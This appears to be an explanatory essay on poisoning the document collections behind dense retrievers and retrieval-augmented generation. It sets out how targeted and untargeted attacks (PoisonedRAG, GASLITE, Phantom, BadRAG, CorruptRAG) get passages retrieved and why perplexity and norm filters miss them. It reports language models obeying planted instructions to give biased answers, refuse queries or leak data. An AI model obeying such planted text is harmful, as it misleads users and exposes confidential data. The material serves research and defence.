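# Why targeted poisoning of retrieval corpora can evade perplexity and norm-based defences

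## Dense retrieval and how its corpus can be poisoned

Dense retrieval is a way of searching a collection of texts by meaning. A model called a dense retriever turns queries and passages into vectors and returns the passages whose vectors score highest against the query's. Many search engines and chatbots use it to find texts that a language model then uses to write an answer. In corpus poisoning, an attacker plants texts in the collection without changing the retriever. The attacker may want these texts to appear for almost any query (untargeted poisoning), or for chosen questions, chosen topics, or queries that contain a trigger, such as a particular name (targeted poisoning).

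In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) built untargeted passages and noticed that the text was gibberish and the vectors were unusually long. Checking for either property seemed enough to stop the attack. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, separated the planted passages from Wikipedia text almost perfectly by the probability it assigned to their wording. Capping the length of every passage's vector cut the attack's success rate from 99.4% to 0.6%. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested filters based on the same two properties against 13 later attacks, which all aim at chosen questions or at triggers. One filter used perplexity, a language model's measure of how surprising a text is, and the other used the norm, which is the length of a vector.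 On Natural Questions, a standard set of real search queries, neither filter lowered any attack's success rate by more than two percentage points.

Targeting is at best part of the reason the later attacks evaded the defences. Many of them also consist of ordinary sentences, unlike the 2023 passages, and the benchmark ranks passages by a score that ignores vector length.

### How a dense retriever ranks passages

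Before any queries arrive, the operator splits the documents into passages, and an encoder (a neural network that maps text to a list of numbers) gives each passage a vector, called its embedding. The encoder then embeds each query as it arrives. The retriever scores the query's embedding against the stored ones and returns the k best passages, the "top k". Zhang and colleagues use a k of 5, while Zhong and colleagues mostly use 20. Many systems add a reranker, a slower model that reorders the candidates before the final selection, as Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*.

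Training gives a question and the passage that answers it similar embeddings, so the retriever can match them even when they share few words. The procedure does not check whether a passage is true or even readable.

Two scoring rules are common. The dot product multiplies the two embeddings entry by entry and adds up the results:

q · p = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₙpₙ

Cosine similarity divides that sum by the norms of both embeddings:

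cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

The norm ‖p‖ of a passage embedding p is its l2 norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between the query and passage embeddings, whereas the dot product also scales with the passage's norm.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but two are enough to show how dot product and cosine similarity can rank passages differently. Suppose a query is at (3, 4), with norm 5, passage A is at (4, 3), also with norm 5, and passage B is at (10, 0), with norm 10. The dot product gives A a score of 3×4 + 4×3 = 24 and B a score of 3×10 + 4×0 = 30, so B ranks first. Cosine similarity gives A 24/25 = 0.96 and B 30/50 = 0.60, so A ranks first. B's direction is further from the query's, but its larger norm gives it the higher dot product. If the operator caps all norms at 5, B shrinks to (5, 0), its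 dot product falls to 15, and A ranks first under both measures.

An attacker targeting a dot-product retriever can thus manipulate the norm of a passage's embedding as well as its direction. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found the dot product more susceptible to poisoning than cosine similarity, particularly when the attacker has the retriever's parameters. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, compared nine retrievers and also found the dot-product models more vulnerable.

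They also found that Contriever, the retriever used in both results above, is unusually easy to attack, so any single result should be generalised with some caution. Newer retrievers may be more robust. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* that encoders adapted from large language models are replacing older ones built on BERT, a 2018 model. The newer encoders held up better against poisoning by an attacker who knows the retriever's weights. Passages that such an attacker optimised for one retriever mostly failed when tried unchanged on another.

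### From retrieved passages to an answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system puts the retriever's top k passages into a prompt with the user's question, and a language model writes its answer from that material. This lets the model use recent or private information that was not in its training data. It also lets anyone who gets a passage into the top k influence the answer.

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) give two conditions that a planted text must meet. The retrieval condition is that the text ranks in the top k for the question, and the generation condition is that, once retrieved, it leads the language model to the attacker's answer. In their running example, the question is "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" and the planted answer is "Tim Cook". Gibberish can meet the first condition without meeting the second, which is enough to do harm in a search engine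 because it pushes useful results down the page. But Zou and colleagues found that the 2023 passages did little to make a language model give a chosen wrong answer.

### Who can plant text

Anyone can edit most of Wikipedia, post on Reddit or put up a web page, and RAG systems draw on all of these. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents, which is far more than their attack needs. Adding five texts per question to a collection of about 2.7 million produced the attacker's answer for 97% of the questions.

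Fewer people can add documents to a private collection than to a public one, but few private collections are completely closed. *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia et al., 2025) gives hospital patient records and staff notes as examples of what such a collection may hold. Any insider who can file a document there can plant a malicious one. Ben-Tov and Sharif add the example of customer-service records, which are partly written by customers. Commercial products that use shared document stores have already proved vulnerable. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) cites a report by Zenity Labs, a security company, that a single document was enough to mislead Microsoft 365 Copilot reliably. It also cites Noma Security, whose researchers showed that an indexed document with hidden instructions could make Google Gemini leak confidential data.

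The usual threat model, meaning the assumptions about what the attacker can and cannot do, lets the attacker add documents but not read or delete existing ones. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, call this insert-only access. Studies differ on whether the attacker has the retriever's parameters (the white-box setting) or not (the black-box setting). White-box access is plausible because many systems run on public models. Ben-Tov and Sharif counted over 300 million downloads of one small open retriever by February 2025.

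Corpus poisoning differs from training-data poisoning, where an attacker corrupts the examples from which a model learns. Training-data poisoning changes the model, so it has to happen before or during training, and Zou and colleagues point out that this is hard to arrange when the model comes from a company such as Meta or Google. Corpus poisoning leaves the model unchanged, takes effect as soon as the operator indexes the planted text, and ends when the operator removes it. This mostly helps the defender, because the planted text and its vectors are in the collection, where a filter can inspect them.

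### Scope and wording

Accounts of poisoning attacks often conflate how many queries the attack aims at with how the attacker produces the text. Zou and colleagues, for instance, distinguish their attack from the 2023 one on both counts at once. The older passages were meaningless and were retrieved for indiscriminate questions, while theirs are meaningful and are retrieved for chosen questions. Both contrasts are accurate, but neither implies the other. The word "targeted" adds to the confusion. Zhong and colleagues use it to describe the message rather than the queries, in a variant of their attack where every passage opens with a fixed conspiracy slogan but still aims at a broad range of queries.

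Ben-Tov and Sharif distinguish attackers who know the exact queries they want to attack, attackers who aim at one concept (such as every question about Harry Potter) and attackers who aim at almost any query. Attacks on known queries or a single concept are targeted poisoning, as are attacks that depend on a trigger. Only attacks on almost any query are untargeted.

Wording is a separate matter. Gradient-crafted text comes from an optimisation procedure that swaps tokens (words or pieces of words) to raise the retriever's similarity score, usually with no regard for sense. The alternative is ordinary prose, which a person or a language model writes in the normal way. Crossing scope with wording gives four combinations:

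| | Gradient-crafted text | Ordinary prose |
|---|---|---|
| **Untargeted** | The 2023 attack by Zhong and colleagues | No established example |
| **Targeted** | GASLITE aimed at one concept, by Ben-Tov and Sharif | Black-box PoisonedRAG, by Zou and colleagues |

The attacks are less neatly divided than the table implies, and gradient-crafted text and ordinary prose are better thought of as two ends of a scale. A GASLITE passage joins a readable message to an optimised string, and white-box PoisonedRAG is a similar hybrid. Black-box PoisonedRAG uses the target question followed by a claim from a language model, according to the comparison of attacks in *ToxicRAG* (2026). The passages in *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) also fall between the two ends, because they are nonsense but resemble natural text more closely than earlier attacks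 did, and they are hard to detect by perplexity.

The cell is empty because all the untargeted attacks that Tran and colleagues list in their survey depend on optimisation or on a search over tokens. One of them, *UniC-RAG* (2025), jointly optimises a small set of texts to affect many unrelated queries. A likely reason for the gap is that an ordinary passage has a particular subject, so its embedding lies near queries on that subject and far from the rest. Prose that suits every query at once may therefore be very hard to write, though nobody seems to have proved it impossible.

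An attack's scope and wording affect the two filters differently. A perplexity filter takes only the text as input, so the number of queries an attack targets can change the result only by changing the wording. Vector length is more directly linked to scope. Zhong and colleagues reasoned that no passage can point towards a wide range of queries at once, so an untargeted attacker has to rely mainly on a long vector to get a high dot product. They also warned that narrower attacks might not show the same anomaly. When a filter misses black-box PoisonedRAG, then, a defender can't tell from the miss alone whether narrow scope or natural wording was responsible.

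### Measuring attacks and filters

Attack success rate is the share of targeted queries for which the attack works, but studies define success differently. Zhong and colleagues count an attack as successful if at least one planted passage reaches the top k results. Zou and colleagues use a stricter test, in which the language model has to give the attacker's answer. Zhang and colleagues also look at the final answer, but for some of their attacks success means a refusal such as "I don't know". They use 100 queries for each category of attack, and GPT-4o-mini judges the outputs and, by default, also writes the answers.

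Results vary with the experimental set-up, even when the definition is the same. Black-box PoisonedRAG reached 97% on Natural Questions in the original study but 62% in the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to the choice of language model. It is safest to compare results with and without a filter within the same study.

Evaluating a filter requires measuring its false-positive rate, the share of harmless texts that it wrongly flags. Even when this rate is low, most flagged passages can be harmless, because nearly everything in a collection is harmless. The Natural Questions collection holds about 2.68 million passages, so a filter with a false-positive rate of 1% would flag roughly 26,800 harmless ones. An attacker who plants five texts for each of 100 questions adds only 500, so even if the filter caught them all, about 98% of the passages it flagged would be harmless. The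 problem shrinks when the filter screens only the few passages that the retriever has just returned, though a wrongly flagged passage may then be the one with the right answer.

AUC, also written AUROC, is the chance that a detector scores a random poisoned text as more suspicious than a random clean one. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing. AUC is convenient because it does not depend on where the operator sets the detection threshold, but for the same reason a high AUC can coincide with poor detection at a particular threshold. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, scored PoisonedRAG's passages by their perplexity under GPT-2 and obtained an AUC of 0.773, because the poisoned passages tended to have somewhat higher perplexity than clean ones. When they set the threshold so that only 1% of clean passages would exceed it, the filter caught none of the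 poisoned passages.

Evaluations should therefore report the false-positive rate and miss rate alongside the AUC, both at the threshold the operator would use. Published work often omits these rates. Of the 21 defence evaluations that Kumar and Sahaym surveyed, 12 gave no false-positive rate at the deployed threshold.

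## How untargeted poisoning works

Earlier attacks on search systems edited a passage to change its rank for one or a few queries. Zhong and colleagues wanted a handful of planted passages to appear for queries the attacker had never seen. They assumed the attacker had the retriever's weights and a sample of typical queries, and measured success on separate test queries.

### Matching the average query

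The attack looks for a passage whose average similarity to the sample queries is as high as possible. With dot products, this goal takes a simple form. If q⁽¹⁾ to q⁽ᵐ⁾ are the embeddings of m sample queries and p is the embedding of the passage, then

(q⁽¹⁾ · p + q⁽²⁾ · p + … + q⁽ᵐ⁾ · p) / m = q̄ · p

where q̄ is the average of the query embeddings. The attacker can therefore ignore the individual queries and aim at one vector. For example, queries at (3, 4) and (5, 0) have the average (4, 2). A passage at (4, 2) scores 20 against each query and 20 against the average.

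Replacing each batch of queries with its average embedding also works in practice. When Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) did this in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, the time needed to produce one passage fell from about four hours to 15 minutes, and success rates stayed broadly similar.

To reach the top 20 for a query, a passage has to outscore nearly every genuine passage for that query. A passage with a high average score across queries may still never do this if its scores on individual queries are all middling. The problem gets worse as the queries become more varied. If m query embeddings have the same length and lie at right angles to one another, the cosine similarity between their average and any one of them is 1/√m, which is 0.71 for two queries and 0.1 for a hundred. Real queries are less spread out than this, but their similarity to the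 average also tends to fall as they become more varied.

Zhong and colleagues therefore grouped sample queries with similar embeddings using k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and built one passage for each group. Each group's average embedding then lies closer to its queries. The groups are still large. Natural Questions has 132,803 training questions, so if there are 50 passages, each passage has to serve about 2,650 questions on average.

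The hard part is finding a text whose embedding matches the average well. The attack starts from an ordinary passage and swaps one token at a time, using a technique called HotFlip. It chooses replacements that are likely to raise the similarity, based on the retriever's gradients, which indicate how its output would respond to small changes in the input. It then keeps the swaps that do raise the similarity.

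### Why the passages are gibberish

One group in Zhong and colleagues' examples consists of basketball questions, such as when Dell Curry retired from the NBA. The passage for this group includes the words "rookie russell arbitration outrageous bull mega litter bulls elk parades". Some of the words relate to basketball (Russell is a famous player and the Bulls are a famous team), but the string as a whole doesn't form a sentence.

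A person could write a sensible article for a group of questions about basketball, but other groups have no common subject. One includes questions that share little beyond opening with "how", such as how many Finger Lakes there are in New York State, how many judges sit on the Supreme Court and how strong the 2011 earthquake in Japan was. A list with one fact for each of 2,650 such questions would be readable but far too long for a passage.

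The search is also unlikely to reach readable text by chance. Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024), in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, calculate that a vocabulary of 32,500 tokens allows about 10¹³⁵ sequences of 30 tokens. Nearly all of these are meaningless. Su and colleagues developed a more systematic version of token swapping but acknowledge that its output often lacks coherence too, which makes it easy to filter.

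The variant with a fixed conspiracy slogan gives some idea of how much readable wording weakens an untargeted attack. On Contriever, the slogan cut the success rate of a single passage from 84.2% to 11.7%, and that of ten passages from 98.1% to 59.6%. The main cause is probably that the slogan's meaning pulled the passage's embedding away from the average query. The slogan also leaves fewer tokens free for optimisation, but this probably matters less, because passages of 20 tokens worked as well as passages of 50 in a separate test on a fine-tuned version of Contriever.

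The strings that Ben-Tov and Sharif optimise with GASLITE are just as unreadable when aimed at one question as when aimed at many. But an attacker targeting one question can also use ordinary prose.

In the attack from *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval*, each passage imitates the embedding of one existing document rather than an average of many queries. The paper credits the relatively low perplexity of its output to the model that turns altered embeddings back into text, so the result does not show how much imitating a single document contributed.

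### How well the attack worked

The table shows the share of Natural Questions test queries for which at least one planted passage reached the top 20. Each cell's first figure is from Zhong and colleagues, and the second is from the 2025 reproduction, which reran their code. DPR and ANCE are dense retrievers trained on questions paired with relevant passages, while the basic version of Contriever was trained on text without such pairs. MS MARCO is a large collection of web passages and real search queries.

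| Retriever | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% / 80.1% | 98.1% / 97.2% | 99.4% / 99.2% |
| Contriever, fine-tuned on MS MARCO | 0.5% / 48.4% | 52.5% / 84.0% | 80.9% / 96.0% |
| ANCE | 1.0% / 1.0% | 14.7% / 14.3% | 34.3% / 34.5% |
| DPR, trained on several datasets | 0.0% / 0.0% | 10.6% / 7.0% | 28.3% / 24.4% |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 0.0% / 0.0% | 3.8% / 1.3% | 18.8% / 7.0% |

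Fifty passages make up about 0.002% of the collection. When Zhong and colleagues planted 500 passages, the attack succeeded on at least half of the test queries for each of the five retrievers.

Li and colleagues judged the original results largely reproducible. The biggest discrepancy is for one passage against the fine-tuned Contriever, where they got 48.4% instead of 0.5%. They suspect a typo in the original paper but got no reply when they asked its authors. A single typo would not explain their figures for 10 and 50 passages, which are also well above the original ones.

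The passages also worked in collections they were not built for. Zhong and colleagues took 50 passages optimised for Natural Questions on Contriever and planted them in other collections. The attack succeeded on 94.1% of questions about finance and 97.2% of questions from the website Quora. The lowest rate was 69.6%, on a collection of arguments.

A further experiment tested whether these results came from overlap between the sample queries and the new ones. On a collection of scientific papers, at least one of the full set of 50 passages reached the top 20 for 76.1% of queries. With only the passage built for the group closest to each query, the rate fell to 28.6%. So for almost half of the queries, only passages built for other groups reached the top 20. Abnormally long embeddings explain this better than similar meaning does, since they raise the dot product with many queries at once.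 One of the paper's two defences exploits this abnormal length.

The attack had no effect on BM25, a standard keyword search method that scores passages by the words they share with the query. Passages optimised against Contriever never reached BM25's top 20. Zhong and colleagues also tried optimising passages against BM25, which produced texts such as the word "what" repeated 50 times. The success rate was still 0%. BM25 gives little weight to common words and diminishing credit for repetition, so repeating "what" adds almost nothing to a passage's score.

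ColBERT, a retriever that stores several vectors per passage instead of one, was somewhat vulnerable. An attack with fifty passages succeeded on 11.5% of queries, and on 20.1% when the passages were five times as long.

Zhong and colleagues tested whether passages built for one retriever also worked on others. The attack succeeded on fewer than 0.5% of queries when passages were moved between the two versions of Contriever, and on none when they were moved between unrelated models. An operator whose retriever has private weights is therefore fairly safe from passages built for a public one. An attacker might do better by first training a copy of the private model, but these experiments did not test that.

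### Why the best-known figures overstate the danger

The success rates of 98% and 99% come from a set-up that favours the attacker, partly because Zhong and colleagues gave the optimised tokens straight to the retriever. A real attacker has to plant text. Ben-Tov and Sharif point out that the retriever splits this text into tokens again, and the result may differ from the sequence the attacker optimised. In one of their examples, the tokens "di", "se", "rc" and "itia" join up as "disercitia", which the tokeniser then splits into "di", "ser", "cit" and "ia". The new tokens give a different embedding, which may lose the similarity the attacker optimised for.

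The loss can be large. On MS MARCO, Zhong and colleagues reported a 98.6% success rate for 50 passages against Contriever. When Ben-Tov and Sharif used the same attack to make 100 passages and planted them as text, only 4.4% of queries returned one in the top ten. Tokenisation doesn't explain the whole gap, because Ben-Tov and Sharif also counted the top ten results instead of the top 20, opened every passage with a fixed toxic statement and limited the computing time. But in attacks on single concepts, they found that the method's success rose when they supplied the tokens directly. Their own attack, GASLITE, avoids the problem, so defenders can't rely on tokenisation for protection.

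The choice of retriever matters at least as much. Su and colleagues tested a crude baseline that swaps tokens at random, without using gradients, and keeps the swaps that help. One such passage reached the top 20 for 80% of Natural Questions queries on Contriever, compared with 31% on ANCE and under 2% on the version of DPR trained on that dataset. Contriever is so easy to attack that tests on it show little difference between sophisticated and crude methods.

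These percentages can be compared only with one another, because Su and colleagues searched a random sample of 10,000 passages instead of the full 2.68 million. With one planted passage, their version of HotFlip succeeded on 66% of queries against ANCE, while Zhong and colleagues got 1%. The two set-ups differ in other ways, but a planted passage competes with far fewer passages in a small collection, so tests on small collections can also exaggerate the risk.

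Dot-product scoring only partly explains Contriever's weakness, since DPR and ANCE also use it and were much harder to attack. Contriever seems to differ in how much an attacker can lengthen its embeddings. In the 2025 reproduction, Li and colleagues ran a version of the attack that needs no sample queries and compared the lengths of planted and normal embeddings. For Contriever, the planted embeddings averaged 8.51 against 1.69, about five times the normal length. For Dragon+, a newer dot-product retriever, they averaged 70.87 against 65.65, only 8% longer, and the attack had little effect. Ben-Tov and Sharif leave open why some models allow so much more lengthening than others.

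In their 2026 study, Li and colleagues ran the attack with 50 passages on the fine-tuned Contriever and seven newer retrievers. On Natural Questions, it succeeded on 94.8% of queries for Contriever and at most 21.2% for any of the others. The rate for GTE, one of the newer retrievers, was zero on all three datasets tested. Contriever was the only one of the eight that used the dot product, but it was also the oldest and smallest, so the comparison cannot show which of these differences mattered most. Some newer retrievers were more vulnerable on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two passages. The attack succeeded there on 55.0% of queries for BGE-M3 and 43.8% for Linq.

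When a retriever ignores embedding length, an untargeted attack's success depends on how tightly query embeddings cluster. Ben-Tov and Sharif estimated the attack's limits by planting average query vectors directly instead of text. On MS MARCO, 100 of these vectors reached the top ten for 47% of queries on E5, a cosine-similarity retriever, but for only 1.3% on MiniLM. E5 gives even unrelated texts fairly similar embeddings, so one average can lie close to many queries, whereas MiniLM spreads embeddings out more. Against a retriever like MiniLM, better token swapping would hardly help, because even a text that matched an average query vector perfectly would rarely be retrieved. The attacker would have to plant many more passages or aim at a narrower set of queries.

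## How targeted poisoning works and why attackers turned to it

An attacker who cares about one question only needs a passage that outranks its competitors for that question, rather than one that resembles thousands of different queries. Including the question in the passage helps, because it makes the passage more similar to the question. Attacks on a whole topic or a trigger word are harder, because the attacker can't know exactly what users will type.

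### One question

The two conditions in PoisonedRAG can conflict. A text identical to the question would rank very high but contain no answer, while a plausible false article might rank too low to reach the language model. Zou and colleagues therefore build each text from two parts, one to get it retrieved and one that states the false answer. A language model writes the second part, which is about 30 words long. In the black-box version, the first part is the question itself. In the white-box version, the attacker starts from the question and swaps tokens to raise the similarity score.

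Zou and colleagues also tested the copied question and the false passage separately on Natural Questions, planting five texts per question in a system that retrieved the top five. Texts containing only the question filled all five places, but the system gave the attacker's answer just 3% of the time. Texts containing only the false passage filled 48% of the places and succeeded for 69% of the questions. Texts with both parts filled 96% of the places and succeeded for 97% of the questions. The white-box version filled every place but had the same success rate. On HotpotQA, the false passages alone succeeded for every question.

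Copying the question into a planted passage works less well when the attacker's message is unrelated to the question. Ben-Tov and Sharif attached copies of the question to unrelated toxic statements and planted one such passage per question in MS MARCO. Depending on the retriever, the passage reached the top ten for between 31% and 96% of questions. ANCE had the lowest figure, 31%, yet 91% of PoisonedRAG's black-box texts reached the top five with the same retriever and collection. PoisonedRAG's false claims are about the subject of the question, which probably explains most of the difference.

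Users may also phrase the question differently, but the attack often still works. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 write five paraphrases of each question, and the success rate on Natural Questions fell only from 97% to 87%, as one would expect from a system that searches by meaning. These results suggest otherwise than Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024), who argue in *BadRAG* that a passage written for "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" would fail if someone asked "Who holds the position of CEO at OpenAI?"

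PoisonedRAG did worse against an agent, a language model that works in steps and writes its own search queries. The black-box version succeeded for 72% of questions from Natural Questions and 52% from MS MARCO. But a larger collection gave little protection, since the attack still succeeded for 95% of questions from Natural Questions when the collection held 21 million Wikipedia passages.

In most of these tests, the planted texts displaced nearly all the genuine ones from the top five results. When the system retrieved 50 passages, the attack's success rate on HotpotQA fell from 99% to 41%. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to do without this numerical advantage in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, which has the same lead author as the benchmark. Their attack, CorruptRAG, uses one planted text per question.

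Because a single planted text competes with several genuine ones, CorruptRAG's text both asserts the false answer and presents the correct one as outdated. This can lead the language model to disregard the genuine passages as old information. A second version of the attack uses a language model to rewrite the text as more natural prose, so that the false claim may also affect answers to related questions.

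With one planted text per question on Natural Questions, and GPT-4o-mini writing the answers, the two versions of CorruptRAG succeeded for 97% and 95% of questions, compared with 69% for black-box PoisonedRAG. CorruptRAG's success rates stayed similar when the system retrieved 30 passages instead of five. The attacker has to know the correct answer, but this is easy for the short factual questions in these tests. Neither study shows how well the methods work on open-ended questions, which may have no single answer to discredit.

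### One topic

An attacker who wants to reach everyone asking about Harry Potter can't copy all their questions, so GASLITE optimises a passage towards the average embedding of some sample queries. Untargeted poisoning does the same, but here all the samples concern one subject, so their embeddings tend to point in similar directions and the average lies close to each of them. The optimised part of one Harry Potter passage reads "So wizard tickets ideally ages Radcliffe trilogy typically 194 movies". Like the basketball passage from the 2023 attack, it is ungrammatical but contains several words related to its subject.

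Ben-Tov and Sharif tested eight concepts from MS MARCO. For each concept, they used half the queries to build ten passages, planted these in a collection of 8.8 million, and measured success on the other half. On six of the nine retrievers tested, at least one planted passage reached the top ten for more than half of the unseen queries, averaged over the concepts. On Contriever, planting one passage was enough to reach the top ten every time. Filling the passages with copies of the first half of the queries mostly failed, except on Contriever.

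On all nine retrievers, GASLITE achieved most of the effect that Ben-Tov and Sharif got by planting the average query vectors directly, so better text optimisation would add little. Of three more recent retrievers, Qwen3-Embedding and GTE-ModernBERT were about as vulnerable as the average of the original nine, and Stella was slightly more robust.

### One trigger

In a trigger attack, the attacker picks a word or name and tries to make a passage appear in the results for every query that contains it, and for no others.

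Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2024), in *Phantom*, start with a set of ordinary queries and make a second copy of each with the trigger added. They then look for a passage that is similar to the queries with the trigger and dissimilar to those without it. If t is the average embedding of the queries with the trigger, c is the average without it, and p is the embedding of the passage, the average difference in dot product is

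t · p − c · p = (t − c) · p

The passage's embedding should therefore point in the direction that the trigger shifts a query's embedding. If c is (1, 4) and t is (4, 4), a passage at (3, 4) scores 28 with the trigger and 19 without it, a difference of 9. A passage at (5, 0), which has the same norm, scores 20 and 5, a difference of 15. The second passage scores lower on triggered queries, but it's much less likely to be retrieved for clean ones.

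BadRAG uses a different formula with the same purpose, rewarding similarity to triggered queries and penalising similarity to all others. Xue and colleagues also extend the idea to sets of related triggers, such as 40 keywords connected with Donald Trump. It is hard to match queries containing such different words with a single passage, so they group triggers that call for similar passages and build one passage per group. With ten planted passages, grouping raised the success rate from 29.6% to 98.2%.

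The table gives their results on Natural Questions, as the share of queries for which at least one planted passage appeared.

| Retriever | With trigger, top 1 | With trigger, top 10 | Clean, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 98.2% | 99.9% | 0.43% |
| ANCE | 61.6% | 74.9% | 0.18% |
| DPR | 13.9% | 16.9% | 0.11% |

All three retrievers rarely returned the passages for clean queries, but only Contriever returned them almost every time the trigger was present. The collection may also have been small, which would favour the attack. Xue and colleagues describe ten passages as 0.04% of the corpus, which implies about 25,000 passages, roughly a hundredth of the full Natural Questions collection.

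Trigger attacks seem to need optimised text. Chaudhari and colleagues tried a passage that just repeated the trigger many times, and it never reached the top results. A trigger such as a name is usually a small part of a query, so a passage containing nothing else may not resemble the whole query closely enough. Phantom and BadRAG both use token swapping, and Xue and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting retrieval text is meaningless. Although these attacks are narrow in scope, part of each passage still looks like the gibberish used in 2023.

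The rest of a Phantom passage contains an instruction to the language model, such as to criticise a brand or refuse to answer. Chaudhari and colleagues tested this with Contriever and four language models, using 25 queries per trigger. Under attack, the models gave the biased answers the attacker wanted for 80% to 96% of queries, depending on the model and trigger, compared with none without the attack.

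The results for refusals look similar, at 67% to 100%, but are less impressive because the models already refused 7% to 57% of the same queries without an attack. The weakest result was for Gemma-7B on queries mentioning Spotify, where the refusal rate rose only from 57.3% to 66.7%.

BadRAG can bias answers without inventing facts. The attacker plants material from genuine but one-sided articles, so checking each statement for accuracy might find nothing wrong. In one test, this raised the share of GPT-4's answers to queries about Trump that were negative from 0.22% to 72%.

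Chaudhari and colleagues also attacked Chat with RTX, an NVIDIA application that answers questions from files on the user's own computer. They didn't know which retriever it used, so they optimised their poisoned passage on Contriever. When a query contained "Xbox", the passage ranked first and the language model followed the instruction in it. This is notable because passages optimised for one retriever often fail on another. However, the researchers tried only two triggers here and reported examples instead of a success rate. They disclosed the attack to NVIDIA.

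### How success depends on scope

Scopes are hard to compare across these studies because the retrievers, collections and measures of success differ. GASLITE provides a better comparison because Ben-Tov and Sharif used the same method, the same nine retrievers and the same collection, MS MARCO, each time.

| Target | Planted passages | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One known query | 1 | First place every time, on all nine retrievers |
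| Unseen queries on one concept | 10 | Top ten for over half of queries, on six of nine |
| Unseen queries on any subject | 100 | Top ten for 5% to 20% of queries, on most retrievers |

An attacker can thus reach a chosen query far more reliably than an arbitrary one, and with fewer passages. But each untargeted passage may reach more queries. The untargeted experiment had about 7,000 test queries, so a success rate of 5% to 20% amounts to roughly 350 to 1,400 queries, or 3.5 to 14 per planted passage. A passage for one known question may reach only that question and its paraphrases. Narrow targeting is more efficient for an attacker who cares which queries are affected, but one who wants to spoil as many searches as possible may still do better with untargeted passages.

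### Why an attacker might aim narrowly

Most of the harms researchers describe depend on reaching particular people. Ben-Tov and Sharif compare corpus poisoning to search-engine optimisation, the practice of pushing a page up the rankings, where "targeted queries typically depend on the promoted content or attack context". A false story about a politician is useful to an attacker when it reaches people searching for that politician, but it would look out of place in results about cooking. Zou and colleagues give commercial examples, such as steering product recommendations or falsely reporting that a company faces bankruptcy. Chaudhari and colleagues chose the names of brands and celebrities as triggers partly because an attack could cause those brands and celebrities "significant reputation damage".

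Narrow attacks can also take less work. Black-box PoisonedRAG needs no access to the retriever, and on Natural Questions it averaged 1.62 GPT-4 calls per false passage. The 2023 attack needs the retriever's weights and a much slower search for each passage. But this advantage applies mainly to attacks on known questions. GASLITE, BadRAG and Phantom all need a retriever whose gradients the attacker can compute, either the target's own or a substitute.

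The remaining motive is to avoid detection. Xue and colleagues dismiss attacks that plant passages for every query as "not stealthy", because they compromise the system all the time. PoisonedRAG doesn't affect most untargeted queries. When Zou and colleagues tested 1,000 untargeted questions, the black-box poisoned texts were retrieved for 0.3% of them and changed none of the answers.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues focus instead on the number of planted texts. They argue that using several per question "raises the risk of detection" and requires more resources. PoisonedRAG affects few queries, but anyone who inspected the results for a targeted question would see the same false claim several times.

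Pereira, Maia and Praça (2026) say in *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* that researchers have mostly studied whether these attacks succeed, and have paid less attention to whether a defender could detect the planted text. They argue that a successful attack that is easy to filter "poses a far smaller practical threat", and describe newer work that tries to make poisoned passages more natural and coherent.

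All these motives are researchers' explanations for their own designs. They are plausible, but none comes from studying real attackers, and researchers who propose a new attack have an incentive to present older ones as impractical or easy to catch. Stealth also limits an attack's reach, since a passage for one question does nothing until somebody asks it.

### Broad attacks and real cases

Researchers still develop broad attacks, such as UniC-RAG. *Sweeping Promptable Spoofs under the DirtyRAG*, a 2026 conference paper, presents an attack that doesn't require the attacker to know the query. It criticises attacks that require this knowledge for demanding "an unrealistic level of privilege escalation and cost", such as monitoring conversations and planting text in real time. An operator could prevent such real-time planting by temporarily freezing the collection.

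The criticism seems fair when an attack targets a question that a particular user is asking at that moment. It applies less to PoisonedRAG, whose attacker can choose a common question in advance and doesn't need the exact wording. The paper that makes this criticism also disputes that existing attacks are stealthy, reporting that a trivial perplexity filter can detect their poisoned texts with an AUC of at least 0.9.

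Attackers can also disrupt a system without targeting every query. Pereira and colleagues describe jamming attacks, in which planted "blocker" documents make a system fail to answer a chosen query. Phantom and BadRAG can both make a system refuse to answer when a trigger is present. A company trying to suppress information about a competitor's product, for instance, would have little reason to break the whole search system.

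Saying that attackers "turned to" targeting also slightly oversimplifies the history, since some of the work after 2023 returns to an older aim with new methods. Surveys may exaggerate the change. For example, Tran and colleagues started their literature search from four papers, including PoisonedRAG, none of which is about untargeted corpus poisoning.

The evidence for a shift to targeted poisoning comes from research papers, none of which documents a criminal or political group using it. The attack on Chat with RTX was the researchers' own demonstration. Real cases may have gone unnoticed or unreported, especially if they affected only a few queries.

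## Whether a drop in search quality reveals the attack

Operators usually learn that a search system has gone wrong from users' complaints or from routine tests, which measure how often the system finds the right passage for a fixed set of questions. The argument that targeting hides an attack is that untargeted poisoning affects most queries, so users and tests should both detect it quickly, whereas targeted poisoning affects too few queries for either to detect. Long, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Whispers in Grammars*, use the first half of this argument to motivate a stealthier attack, writing that the 2023 passages "noticeably impair retrieval system functionalities".

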